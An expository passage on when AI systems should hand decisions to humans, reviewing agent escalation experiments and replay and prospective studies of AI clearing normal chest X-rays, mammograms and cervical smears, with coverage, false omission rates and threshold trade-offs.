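On the 320 test episodes, an agent that always handed over would average −0.375 points, and one that never handed over would average −0.875. The weights don't measure real clinical harm, and the benchmark also reports results for other ratios between them. The ranking of two agents can change with the ratio, so an operator should use one based on its own costs.

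An AI agent can make poor handover decisions because it misjudges its chance of success or because it fails to act sensibly on an accurate estimate. Barkan and colleagues separated these causes by offering models a series of nine coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could do about half the jobs, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, and perfect choices would earn 50 cents per offer. The models' choices were roughly sensible given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half of the offers and began to make money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many jobs and roughly broke even.

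The stakes in that experiment never changed, so its result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that models respond too little when the penalty for errors rises. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) directly tested whether models act or escalate, and found that their built-in thresholds for doing so vary widely, even within one family. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini had thresholds 38 percentage points apart. Telling the models the stakes and giving them time to reason brought their decisions close to the best possible, and more training improved them further. The tasks were predictions with two possible outcomes, which are much simpler than deciding whether to abandon a half-finished claim.

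## Studies that replay stored scans: how many could AI clear alone

Chatrath and colleagues had to assume how often clinicians would be right about the cases an agent escalated. Researchers who study medical scans have less to assume, because a hospital's archive already holds the radiologists' decisions and often a record of what happened to the patients later. They use the archive to replay the past:

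1. Collect old scans in the order in which the hospital took them, with the radiologists' reports.
2. Establish which scans really showed disease. The evidence for this is the reference standard. It may be a fresh reading by a panel of specialists, the original report, or a biopsy and later follow-up.
3. Run the AI on every scan to get a score for how likely the scan is to be abnormal.
4. Pretend that every scan scoring below a threshold received an automatic "normal" report and that no radiologist ever saw it. The other scans keep the reading they had.
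5. Count the diseased scans among those the AI cleared.

In most of these studies, "normal" is the only answer the AI can give alone, and all other scans go to a radiologist. Its selective risk is then the false omission rate, the share of cleared scans that come from patients with the disease. Replaying stored scans puts no patient at risk and lets researchers try any number of thresholds on the same scans.

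### Why coverage depends on the patients

A test's sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that it flags, and its specificity is the share of normal scans that it clears. Coverage also depends on how many of the patients are healthy:

coverage = specificity × share of normal scans + (1 − sensitivity) × share of abnormal scans

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested AI software on stored chest X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals in the Danish capital region. The software was ChestLink, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has European approval to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Three chest radiologists supplied the reference standard.

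ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, a specificity of 28%. Because only 28% of the patients had normal films, those 120 were just 7.8% of the total. Counting the ten abnormal films that it also cleared, coverage was 8.5%. Those ten were only 0.9% of the abnormal films but 7.7% of the 130 films cleared, which is the false omission rate. Most of the ten missed findings were trivial.

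The hospitals' own reports had flagged only 72.3% of the abnormal films. ChestLink's higher sensitivity doesn't make it better at reading films, because it also flagged 309 of the 429 normal ones. Flagging every film would give a sensitivity of 100% but save no work.

Coverage was higher among the outpatients in the Danish study, at 11.6%, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. *Large-Scale Study on AI's Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* covers outpatients only, 14,057 of them, and looks for films with "no actionable disease". The AI there cleared almost the same share of the normal films as ChestLink did, with a very different effect on the workload:

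| | Danish hospitals | Outpatient study |
|---|---|---|
| Normal films, as a share of all films | 28% | 71% |
| Share of normal films that the AI cleared | 28% | 29% |
| Correctly cleared films, as a share of all films | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| False omission rate | 7.7% | about 1.5% |

The false omission rate also looks good when few patients are ill. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies, including one of about a million films from India, of which only 0.3% were abnormal. By the review's figures, the AI cleared 99.8% of the films with a false omission rate of 0.1%, which would satisfy the 99.9% standard, but it missed a third of the abnormal films. Clearing every film unread would have produced an error rate of only 0.3%, so an operator also needs to know the sensitivity.

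Vasilev and colleagues report that AI could sort an average of 42.3% of films alone. That average is unreliable because it mixes shares of all films with shares of normal films. For the Danish study, for instance, they used 28%, which is the share of normal films, when the share of all films was 8.5%.

### What a looser threshold buys

The Danish team then tested several thresholds in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), this time with Annalise Enterprise CXR. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?*, this software can detect up to 124 findings. It was not built to certify films as normal, so its maker had to create a score for that purpose. The score was the highest of 85 scaled predictions, one for each finding that would matter, so a film could pass only if all 85 were low.

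Two radiologists classified the chest X-rays of 1,961 patients as "remarkable" (1,231) or "unremarkable" (730). An X-ray with a trivial abnormality counted as unremarkable. The table combines the published shares with miss counts from HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films cleared | Coverage | False omission rate |
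|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 | 9.2% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 | 18.2% | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | 24 | 20.9% | 5.9% |

Moving from the strictest threshold to the middle one clears another 176 films, of which 11 are remarkable. Moving from the middle one to the loosest clears only 53 more, of which 12 are remarkable. In that last step, a hospital would save about four readings for each finding it misses, which is too few to justify the misses unless most of the findings are minor.

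Even the top row is weaker evidence than it looks. With one miss in 180 cleared films, the true false omission rate could be as high as about 2.6%, using the Clopper–Pearson bound described earlier. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same films they report results for, so a hospital that fixed its threshold in advance should expect to do somewhat worse.

They then asked whether the AI's misses were as serious as the radiologists'. The radiologists had missed 158 remarkable films in their hospital reports, so the researchers loosened the AI's threshold until it missed the same number. A chest radiologist graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or a hospital report. A finding was "critical" if he would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked that somebody had acted on it, or explicitly asked for follow-up imaging. It was "clinically significant"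 if he would have expected some action, and "insignificant" if he would have expected none.

| Grade of missed finding | AI | Hospital reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

At equal error rates, the AI missed about twice as many critical findings as the radiologists. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner attributes this to radiologists interpreting a film in light of the patient's situation, which the AI doesn't do. The AI needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4%, compared with the radiologists' 87.2%, to miss as few critical findings as they did.

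All three thresholds in the earlier table pass that test, but some of their misses were still serious. At the 98% threshold, the AI cleared the film of a 67-year-old woman with a tumour that resembled a harmless patch on the lining of the lung. The radiologist who read the film at the time had sent her for a CT scan. At either of the two stricter thresholds, the AI would have passed the film to a radiologist.

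### What counts as a normal film

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that radiologists have no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray. An X-ray that is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may be alarming in a healthy young one, and some unusual features are expected after an operation. They want the profession or its regulators to agree on a definition before any hospital automates these reports.

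*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) is a Dutch replay study of 1,670 films. Three radiologists sorted the films into five grades: normal, clinically irrelevant (such as a medical device), clinically relevant (such as an enlarged heart), urgent and critical. The software, Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted the highest score from 100 to get a normality score, and tried two thresholds on it.

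| What counts as a miss | Strict threshold, 314 films cleared | Maker's default, 753 films cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 60 (19.1%) | 311 (41.3%) |
| Only findings that are clinically relevant or worse | 15 (4.8%) | 109 (14.5%) |
| Only urgent or critical findings | 4 (1.3%) | 28 (3.7%) |

Within each column, the AI clears the same films, but the error rate falls by a factor of ten or more from the top row to the bottom. A hospital that accepts the bottom row's definition of an error could therefore choose a looser threshold than one that insists on the top row's.

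The strict threshold cleared 18.8% of the films in the study, but only 15.1% once Schalekamp and colleagues counted the bedside, children's and incomplete X-rays they had left out. They add that the share of reading time saved would be smaller still, because normal films are the quickest to read.

One of the four urgent misses was a mass near the root of the left lung, which a CT scan confirmed. The software has no category for this kind of finding, and Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that this is why it missed the mass.

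Researchers can also choose a definition of "normal" that counts more of the AI's decisions as errors. In the East Kent study, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Stratify Normal versus Abnormal Chest X-rays*, a film counted as normal only if two radiologists independently said it was. If the AI cleared a film on which they disagreed, that counted as an error.

The Finnish study was much more lenient about what counted as a miss. Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, ran ChestLink on 9,579 films from health centres in Oulu. It cleared 1,701, or 18%. According to the original reports, 156 of the cleared films were abnormal, a false omission rate of 9.2%. Two radiologists then reviewed those 156 and agreed that 147 showed nothing that mattered in primary care, such as healed rib fractures and slight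 thickening around the lungs. That left nine misses, or 0.5% of the cleared films. Four were slightly enlarged hearts, four were faint shadows that might have been mild pneumonia, and one was a small amount of fluid.

Disregarding a healed rib is reasonable, but the radiologists did so only for films that the AI had cleared. If the AI flagged a film with a healed rib, it still counted as a correct detection. The published sensitivity of 99.8% is therefore based on a narrower definition of disease for misses than for detections. Using the original reports as the standard throughout would give about 97%. The radiologists also excused findings visible only from the side, because the software then analysed only frontal views, but those patients would still have received a "normal" report.

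The largest ChestLink replay comes from University Hospital Birmingham. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a version with 82,761 reports, 37,048 of them normal. ChestLink cleared 9,821 films, about 12% of the total. It disagreed with the clinicians' reports on 426 films, or 4.3% of the number cleared. The researchers judged 15 of these disagreements, or 0.15% of the number cleared, clinically significant.

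A figure between those two appears in Oxipit's *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview on the maker's website with the radiologist who led the study. Kale describes a larger set of nearly 200,000 films from one year, of which ChestLink could process 140,000 and cleared just under 15,000. The disagreement rate was 4% at first and 1% after a consultant reviewed the films. So at one hospital, with one product, the error rate is 4% if a miss means any disagreement with the report, 1% if it means an abnormality that a consultant confirms, and 0.15% if it means one that would have affected the patient's care. Only the last is close to the 0.1% that a 99.9% standard allows, and with 15 such misses in 9,821 films, its upper bound is about 0.24%.

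### A worked example with 114,229 mammograms

A biopsy can confirm cancer, so cancer screening has a firmer reference standard than a panel's opinion. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) replayed 114,229 screening mammograms (X-rays of the breast) taken between 2006 and 2023 at one centre in San Francisco. Biopsies confirmed cancer within 12 months of 864 of these mammograms, or 0.76%. Radiologists caught 716 of the cancers by recalling the woman for more tests, and missed the other 148.

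An open-source model called Mirai gave each mammogram a score for the risk of cancer within a year. If it had cleared everything up to a score of 0.20, radiologists would have had 85,220 fewer mammograms to read, a saving of 75%. The cancers would have divided like this:

| | Radiologists had caught | Radiologists had missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the AI | 141 | 82 | 223 |
| Left for radiologists | 575 | 66 | 641 |
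| Total | 716 | 148 | 864 |

Bernstein and colleagues derive three error rates from this table, all with the 85,220 cleared mammograms as the denominator. The gross false omission rate counts every cancer among them:

223 / 85,220 = 0.26%

But radiologists had missed 82 of those 223 cancers anyway, so those women would have been told that all was well with or without the AI. The net false omission rate leaves them out and counts only the cancers that automation would have lost:

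141 / 85,220 = 0.17%

The adjusted rate also gives credit for cancers that radiologists might newly find in the mammograms left to them. They would have fewer to read, a larger share would show cancer, and they would know that the AI had found each one suspicious. If this led them to find 30% of the 66 cancers they had missed in that group, they would gain about 20:

(141 − 20) / 85,220 = 0.14%

The score of 0.20 comes from Youden's J, a standard statistical method that picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Bernstein and colleagues call it mathematically optimal, but because there were 131 mammograms without cancer for every one with it, the threshold is optimal only if one missed cancer is exactly as bad as 131 unnecessary readings. A screening programme would probably consider a missed cancer much worse than that.

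Their other threshold, 0.05, is meant to avoid any increase in missed cancers. At that score the AI clears 41,127 mammograms (36%), including 49 with cancer, of which radiologists had caught 30. The gross rate is 0.12% and the net rate 0.07%. The claim of no additional missed cancers depends entirely on the adjustment. Radiologists had missed 129 cancers among the remaining mammograms, and finding 30% of those would gain 39, more than the 30 lost.

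Nobody has measured that 30%. Bernstein and colleagues chose it as an illustration and say that the true figure is unknown. With a gain of 10%, radiologists would find 13 extra cancers and the programme would lose 17 overall. With no gain it would lose all 30. Their published counts make it possible to work out how large the gain has to be at each level of coverage:

| Coverage | Cancers cleared | Of these, caught by radiologists | Missed cancers among the rest | Gain needed to break even |
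|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 147 | 1% |
| 21% | 17 | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 29% | 31 | 18 | 135 | 13% |
| 36% | 49 | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 53% | 109 | 65 | 104 | 63% |
| 75% | 223 | 141 | 66 | impossible |

If AI cleared more than about 61% of the mammograms, even perfect reading of the rest would not make up for the cancers it missed. At 75%, the programme would still miss 75 more cancers than before. A programme that didn't want to rely on its radiologists improving could let AI clear 10% of the mammograms and lose two of the 716 cancers the radiologists had caught over 17 years.

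The gross rate stays below 0.1% up to 29% coverage, so these mammograms come closer to the 99.9% standard than the chest X-rays do. Much of this is because the disease is rare, since clearing mammograms at random would give a rate of 0.76%. Only the table's 10% coverage row has enough mammograms and few enough cancers to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

False alarms also matter to patients. Of the 41,127 mammograms cleared at 36% coverage, 2,444 came from women whom radiologists had recalled but who did not have cancer. Automation would have spared them the extra tests, avoiding about 81 false alarms for each of the 30 cancers it missed. Some of that benefit could disappear if radiologists became quicker to recall the women whose mammograms they still read.

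### CoDoC: learning from the archive when to defer

The thresholds so far depend on the AI's score and take no account of where clinicians are strong or weak. An archive with both can support the "learning to defer" approach described earlier, in which the system compares its own chance of being right with the person's. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, built such a system at Google and called it CoDoC. It needs only the scores from a diagnostic AI, so it works with commercial products that a hospital is not allowed to modify. It learns its rule as follows:

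1. For each of several thousand old cases, record the AI's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true diagnosis.
2. Divide the cases into four groups, according to whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinicians were right. For each group, draw a smooth curve of how often each score occurs.
3. Use the four curves to estimate, at every score, whether the AI or the clinicians would do better. A weight set by the operator determines how much a missed disease matters compared with a false alarm.
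4. Defer to the clinicians at the scores where they have the advantage.

The smoothing is there because diseased cases are scarce. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted the rule for breast screening on 12,169 cases, of which only 243 were cancers. With so few cancers, many cut-offs fit the old cases equally well but would perform differently on new ones.

CoDoC can clear a woman or recall her for tests without a human reading her mammogram, whereas ChestLink can only clear. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

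| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers, usual procedure | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to detect more | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In the last row, CoDoC detects about as many cancers as the human readers, with roughly 200 fewer false alarms, and reduces the clinicians' workload by 66%. The AI alone detects fewer cancers than the readers and raises more false alarms, so CoDoC does better than either the AI or the readers alone.

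In the row above it, CoDoC detects about 14 more cancers but recalls about 250 more healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues classed its specificity as no worse than the readers', but allowed a margin of five percentage points. The readers' false alarm rate was 3.9%, so CoDoC's could have been more than twice as high and still counted as no worse.

The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial products that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of them. For the other two, they showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have improved the results significantly. A hospital can run the same check on its own archived scans before buying a product.

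### What old scans cannot show

Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC's test as a "hypothetical medical setting", which fits every study in this section. A replay gives each escalated scan the verdict that a radiologist reached without the AI, while reading the full mixture of cases. Bernstein's 30% is an attempt to estimate how those verdicts might change. The same limitation applies to *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, which combines an AI's readings of chest X-rays with an emergency physician's. Flagging a film if either of them saw something gave a sensitivity of 90%, while requiring both to see it gave 45%. But the two had read the films separately, and a physician who knew the AI's reading might have read them differently.

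Disease that nobody diagnosed is harder to account for. In the first Danish study, ChestLink's only critical miss was the film of a 44-year-old man with chest pain and very faint signs of pneumonia. The hospital had also reported the film as normal, but a CT scan five hours later showed the infection. If Plesner and colleagues had used the hospital reports as their reference standard, they would have counted this film as correctly cleared and found no critical misses.

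The Finnish study did use the reports, but where the AI and the original radiologist agreed that a film was normal, the researchers checked only the wording of the report and did not look at the film again. The Birmingham review also concentrated on disagreements. Neither study can detect a mistake that the AI and the radiologist both made, and such mistakes may not be rare, since the Danish reports missed 6.5% of critical films. Follow-up catches some of them if it lasts long enough. Bernstein and colleagues counted cancers for only 12 months after each mammogram, so they would count a woman as healthy if the AI and the radiologist both missed a cancer that took longer to appear.

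Old scans also come from old machines, and Nash and colleagues warn that an AI's performance can drift as hospitals change their equipment, patients or diagnostic criteria. The San Francisco mammograms span 17 years, and for some, the radiologists had three-dimensional images that Mirai can't use. A threshold that would have worked on average since 2006 may be wrong for today's scanners and radiologists.

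Kale proposes running ChestLink in Birmingham for a time in "shadow mode", where it processes new films as they arrive but radiologists still report all of them. That would test it on current equipment and patients, but it would not show how radiologists perform once they no longer read the easy films.

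## Trials on new patients' slides and scans

In a replay of old cases, researchers can choose the threshold after seeing the outcomes. A prospective study runs the system on new patients as they arrive, usually with the threshold already fixed. The oldest prospective studies of selective automation concern cervical smears. A machine was already clearing some smears without human review in the 1990s.

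### AutoPap and the slides nobody looked at

A cervical smear, or Pap smear, is a sample of cells taken from the neck of the womb and placed on a glass slide. Laboratory staff search the slide under a microscope for abnormal cells that could develop into cancer, but most slides have none.

In September 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved NeoPath's AutoPap machine for rechecking slides that a person had already called normal. In this role AutoPap could only add to human review. NeoPath also wanted laboratories to use it as a primary screener, which would examine slides first and file some as normal without anybody looking at them. In September 1996 an FDA advisory panel recommended against this use and asked for more prospective studies, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. NeoPath returned in August 1997 with data on about 31,500 slides, Medtech Insight's *In Brief*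 reports. In January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet, and the FDA approved the new use that May.

*The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology* (Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, 1998) describes the prospective study. Laboratories first read every slide in the usual way and rechecked a random 10%. AutoPap then ranked the same slides. The laboratories filed roughly the lowest-ranked 25% as normal, and staff read the other 75% knowing each slide's score. The highest-ranked slides, about 15%, got a second reading. When the two procedures gave different results, a further review settled which was right.

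The procedure with AutoPap found more of the abnormal slides and raised fewer false alarms. Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* reports that it found 33% more abnormalities. Filing slides can't have produced this gain, because filing can only miss disease. The gain probably came from staff knowing which slides looked suspicious and from giving second readings to those slides instead of a random sample. The extra abnormalities found outnumbered any that filing missed, but comparing totals doesn't show how many were missed.

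*Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, beudamed's copy of the FDA's approval record, describes a machine that files up to 25% of the slides it processes successfully and selects at least 15% for a second manual review. It excludes slides that the laboratory considers high-risk, which according to Oncology NEWS International include those from women with an earlier abnormal result, HIV infection or bleeding after the menopause. Excluding them should lower the false omission rate, because a smaller share of the remaining women have the disease.

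AutoPap later became the FocalPoint Slide Profiler. Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart (2009) explain in *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* that the profiler scores many small areas of a slide, using the features of single cells and cell clumps. It combines these scores into one score between 0 and 1 for the whole slide and files the slide if that score is below a threshold.

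By 2006 several American laboratories were using FocalPoint every day, and Titus (2006) interviewed some of their directors for *How Pap test automation is playing out*. At Kaiser Permanente's regional laboratory in northern California and at Massachusetts General Hospital, no one looked at about a fifth of the slides. David Wilbur, who ran the Massachusetts General laboratory, pointed out that besides saving labour, this avoids false alarms, which can lead to needless treatment. False alarms are the main risk of having people read a group of slides when hardly any are abnormal.

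Excluding high-risk slides was controversial. One laboratory said this lowered the share of slides filed from 23% or 24% to about 18%. Some pathologists thought it perverse to deny the women most at risk a method that found more disease. That objection is reasonable for the ranking but much weaker for the filing. One laboratory ran high-risk slides through the machine and then had staff read them all, which gave those women the benefit of the ranking without the risk of an unread slide.

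### MAVARIC: why filing worked and guided reading did not

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised trial with 72,837 samples from women in Greater Manchester. It tested FocalPoint and a rival machine, the ThinPrep Imaging System. Both can guide a human reader by picking out the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. FocalPoint shows 10 such views and ThinPrep 22, and the reader examines the whole slide only if something in them looks wrong. Unlike ThinPrep, FocalPoint can also mark a slide "no further review", which means the laboratory can file it unread.

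The trial assigned about a third of the samples to ordinary manual reading. The other 48,271 were read both manually and with a machine's help, and doctors acted on the worse of the two results. People therefore fully read even the slides that FocalPoint would have filed, so the researchers could count what filing would have missed while still protecting those women.

The main outcome was CIN2+, which means precancerous changes serious enough to treat, or cancer, confirmed from a tissue sample. The two kinds of reading divided the 707 cases like this:

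| | Manual reading found it | Manual reading missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-assisted reading found it | 577 | 31 |
| Machine-assisted reading missed it | 83 | 16 |

Assisted reading found 608 cases and manual reading found 660, so assisted reading was 8% less sensitive. It let staff read 60% to 80% more slides a day, but Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing it.

FocalPoint put 4,569 of 20,882 slides (22%) in the "no further review" category. Those slides included 10 of the 321 cases of CIN2+ (3.1%). Choosing the same number of slides at random would have missed about 70 cases.

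To find out why assisted reading did worse, reviewers went back to 61 slides on which only the manual reading had picked up the disease. On 46 of them, about three-quarters, the machine had shown the abnormal cells but the person using it had failed to recognise them. On the other 15, the machine had not shown the cells, and FocalPoint had marked six of these slides for filing. Filing therefore explains only about a tenth of the reviewed misses.

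The reviewers found several likely causes. Some views contained very few cells, and others had abnormal cells at the edge. A person reading manually moves across the slide in overlapping steps, so a cell at the edge of one view can appear nearer the middle of the next. A reader guided by the machine loses this overlap and sees less of the surrounding slide. Some staff found the work more monotonous, and four of the five who used the machines preferred manual reading. Staff also worked much faster with FocalPoint, taking 1.6 minutes for a first reading instead of 5.3.

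Filing slides is easier for a machine than guiding a reader. To file a slide correctly, FocalPoint only has to establish that nothing on it looks suspicious, and it can leave every doubtful slide to a person. In guided reading, it has to show the right cells on every abnormal slide, and the person then has to judge the slide from a few fragments. MAVARIC's advice against automation was mostly about guided reading.

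### How many smears could FocalPoint have filed?

FocalPoint also sorted the slides it left for people into five groups by how suspicious they looked, so the trial's counts show what would have happened if laboratories had filed more slides without human review. This table covers only samples from routine screening and excludes the trial's samples from clinics that investigate abnormal results.

| Slides filed unread | Coverage | CIN2+ missed, of 222 cases | False omission rate |
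|---|---|---|---|
| "No further review" only | 22% | 2 (0.9%) | 0.05% |
| Also the least suspicious group | 39% | 11 (5.0%) | 0.17% |
| Also the next group | 55% | 23 (10.4%) | 0.24% |
| Also the middle group | 70% | 43 (19.4%) | 0.36% |

At 70% coverage, filing slides without review would miss almost a fifth of the disease, even though the false omission rate still looks tiny. Disease becomes more common quickly as coverage is extended. The slides marked "no further review" had one case in 1,870, and the next group had one in about 320. Titus mentions that many European laboratories filed up to 50% of their slides. If their patients resembled those in Manchester, they were probably missing close to a tenth of the disease that a full reading would have found.

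The error rate in the first row is below 0.1%, but with only two misses in 3,740 slides, the true rate could be as high as 0.17%.

It could be higher still, because doctors examined few of the women whose slides were judged normal in both readings. Of the 4,569 women whose slides FocalPoint marked for filing, 4,452 had no further examination. If FocalPoint and the manual reader both missed a woman's disease, the trial would usually have counted her as healthy.

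A quick human check didn't help much. In the MAVARIC trial, staff gave each slide marked for filing a "rapid review", a brief look instead of a full reading, and missed all four cases with the most advanced changes. An earlier study that Kitchener and colleagues cite used rapid review to check 24,503 filed slides and estimated that 99.99% were free of disease. That estimate is probably too high, given how little rapid review found in MAVARIC.

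Kitchener and colleagues also calculated that a screening programme would pay about £2,500 for each additional case of CIN2+ found by having people read the slides FocalPoint would file. That is slightly less than the programme's average of roughly £2,850 per case, so by that measure reading those slides was still fairly good value. But the calculation included samples from the clinics as well as routine ones. Among routine samples, staff would have to read about four times as many filed slides to find one case, so the cost might be nearer £10,000. The argument for filing is therefore much stronger if laboratories exclude high-risk women's slides, as the FDA had required.

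### A silent trial of chest X-rays

In a silent trial, the AI processes new patients' scans, but the staff treating those patients don't see its results. Researchers later compare the results with the radiologists' reports. Kale proposed this kind of test for ChestLink in Birmingham, calling it "shadow mode".

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month trial of this kind at five hospital sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The trial used Annalise CXR Enterprise, which the Danish team had run on stored X-rays. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 adult chest X-rays (20%) as normal.

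Software labelled the radiologists' written reports as normal or abnormal, and experts then reviewed cases where the AI disagreed with the label. They set aside 412 cases where the disagreement arose only because the software had misread the report, and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly subtle or overlapping lesions. The table gives the error rate under three definitions of a miss. The first two counts follow from the published percentages, and the second assumes that all 412 labelling errors concerned films the AI had called normal.

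| What counts as a miss | Films | Share of the films the AI called normal |
|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement with the labelled report | about 750 | 6% |
| The same, without the labelling errors | about 340 | 2.7% |
| Clinically significant misses only | 31 | 0.25% |

Storey and colleagues give a miss rate of 0.05%, which is 31 misses divided by all 63,083 films. Most of those films would have gone to a radiologist anyway. A hospital deciding how far to trust an automatic "normal" needs the miss rate among only the films the AI reported as normal, which is 0.25%, or one in 400. That is two and a half times the rate a 99.9% standard allows.

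The labelling errors outnumbered the serious misses by 13 to one. Only expert review revealed that an operator who relied on the software's labels would have badly misjudged the AI. But this review, like the Birmingham one, could not detect disease that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

In the British study, the AI's sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 35%. In the Danish replay, a threshold with 98% sensitivity had cleared 53% of the unremarkable films. The AI cleared about the same share of all films in both studies only because more of the British films were normal. Part of the gap in specificity may come from different definitions of "normal", or from the score the manufacturer built specially for the Danish study. Still, a British hospital relying on the Danish specificity would have expected the AI to clear about 29% of its films, but the AI cleared 20%.

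Storey and colleagues suggest moving these films down the reporting queue, which is more cautious than leaving them unreported. A radiologist would still see each one, so the 31 patients would face a delayed diagnosis instead of a missed one. The saving would also be smaller, because the radiologist's workload would stay the same.

A silent trial can also show that a threshold no longer suits the patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's AI on 115,973 past British mammograms, followed by a silent run on 9,266 new cases at 12 NHS sites, where the AI's output did not affect anyone's care. On the past mammograms, the AI found more cancers than the first human reader. During the silent run, the researchers found a distribution shift and concluded that the threshold needed recalibrating.

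### Mammography studies in which people read every exam

Many European screening programmes, including Britain's, have two radiologists read each mammogram, and some settle disagreements at a consensus meeting. AI can take over part of this work without deciding any case alone, and the largest studies tested such arrangements.

*Nationwide real world implementation of AI* (2025) reports PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. The AI labelled some exams as normal, but two radiologists still read every exam. It also had a "safety net", which warned radiologists when they were about to pass an exam it had rated highly suspicious. PRAIM was observational, and the 119 radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so the exams read with its help may have differed from the others in ways that affect the comparison.

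Because people read everything, PRAIM also shows what would have happened if the AI had closed the "normal" exams alone. It labelled 57% of exams in this way, and the radiologists' later decisions on them were as follows:

| Exams the AI labelled normal | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 8,032 | 5,454 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,905 | 1,162 |
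| Cancers confirmed | 20 | 25 |

In total, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 exams that the AI had labelled normal, or 0.017%. This rate corresponds to the net false omission rate in the San Francisco replay, since it counts only cancers that radiologists caught. At similar coverage, the model in that replay had a net rate of about 0.11%, six times as high. Clearing the exams automatically would have spared about 3,000 women a recall that found no cancer, or 67 for each cancer missed.

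Among exams the AI labelled "normal", radiologists found cancer in 0.013% of those read with AI and 0.023% of those read without it. Radiologists who saw the label recalled a slightly larger share of these women than those who did not, which is evidence against the idea that the label made them look less carefully and miss cancers. The gap may instead exist because radiologists chose to use the AI more often on plainly normal exams. PRAIM reports a bias in reading behaviour and uses it to explain the higher share of "normal" labels among exams read with AI. The rate without AI is safer for planning, and it is still well below 0.1%. Neither rate includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

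Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the safety net's warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, more than they made among the exams labelled normal. A second reader might have caught some of those 204 cancers anyway.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI, so radiologists' preferences could not affect which women had AI. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

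Earlier results had shown 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers detected, without more false positives, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The 44% fall implies that nearly nine in ten exams went to a single reader. The full results followed in January 2026 and include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These matter because they include disease that everyone missed at screening. Gommers and colleagues report that interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, and standard reading detected 73.8%.

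MASAI is strong evidence that AI can decide which exams need a second reader, but much weaker evidence for removing the first reader, because a radiologist could still find cancers in exams the software wrongly rated low-risk. The trial's good results include the cancers that radiologists caught in those exams.

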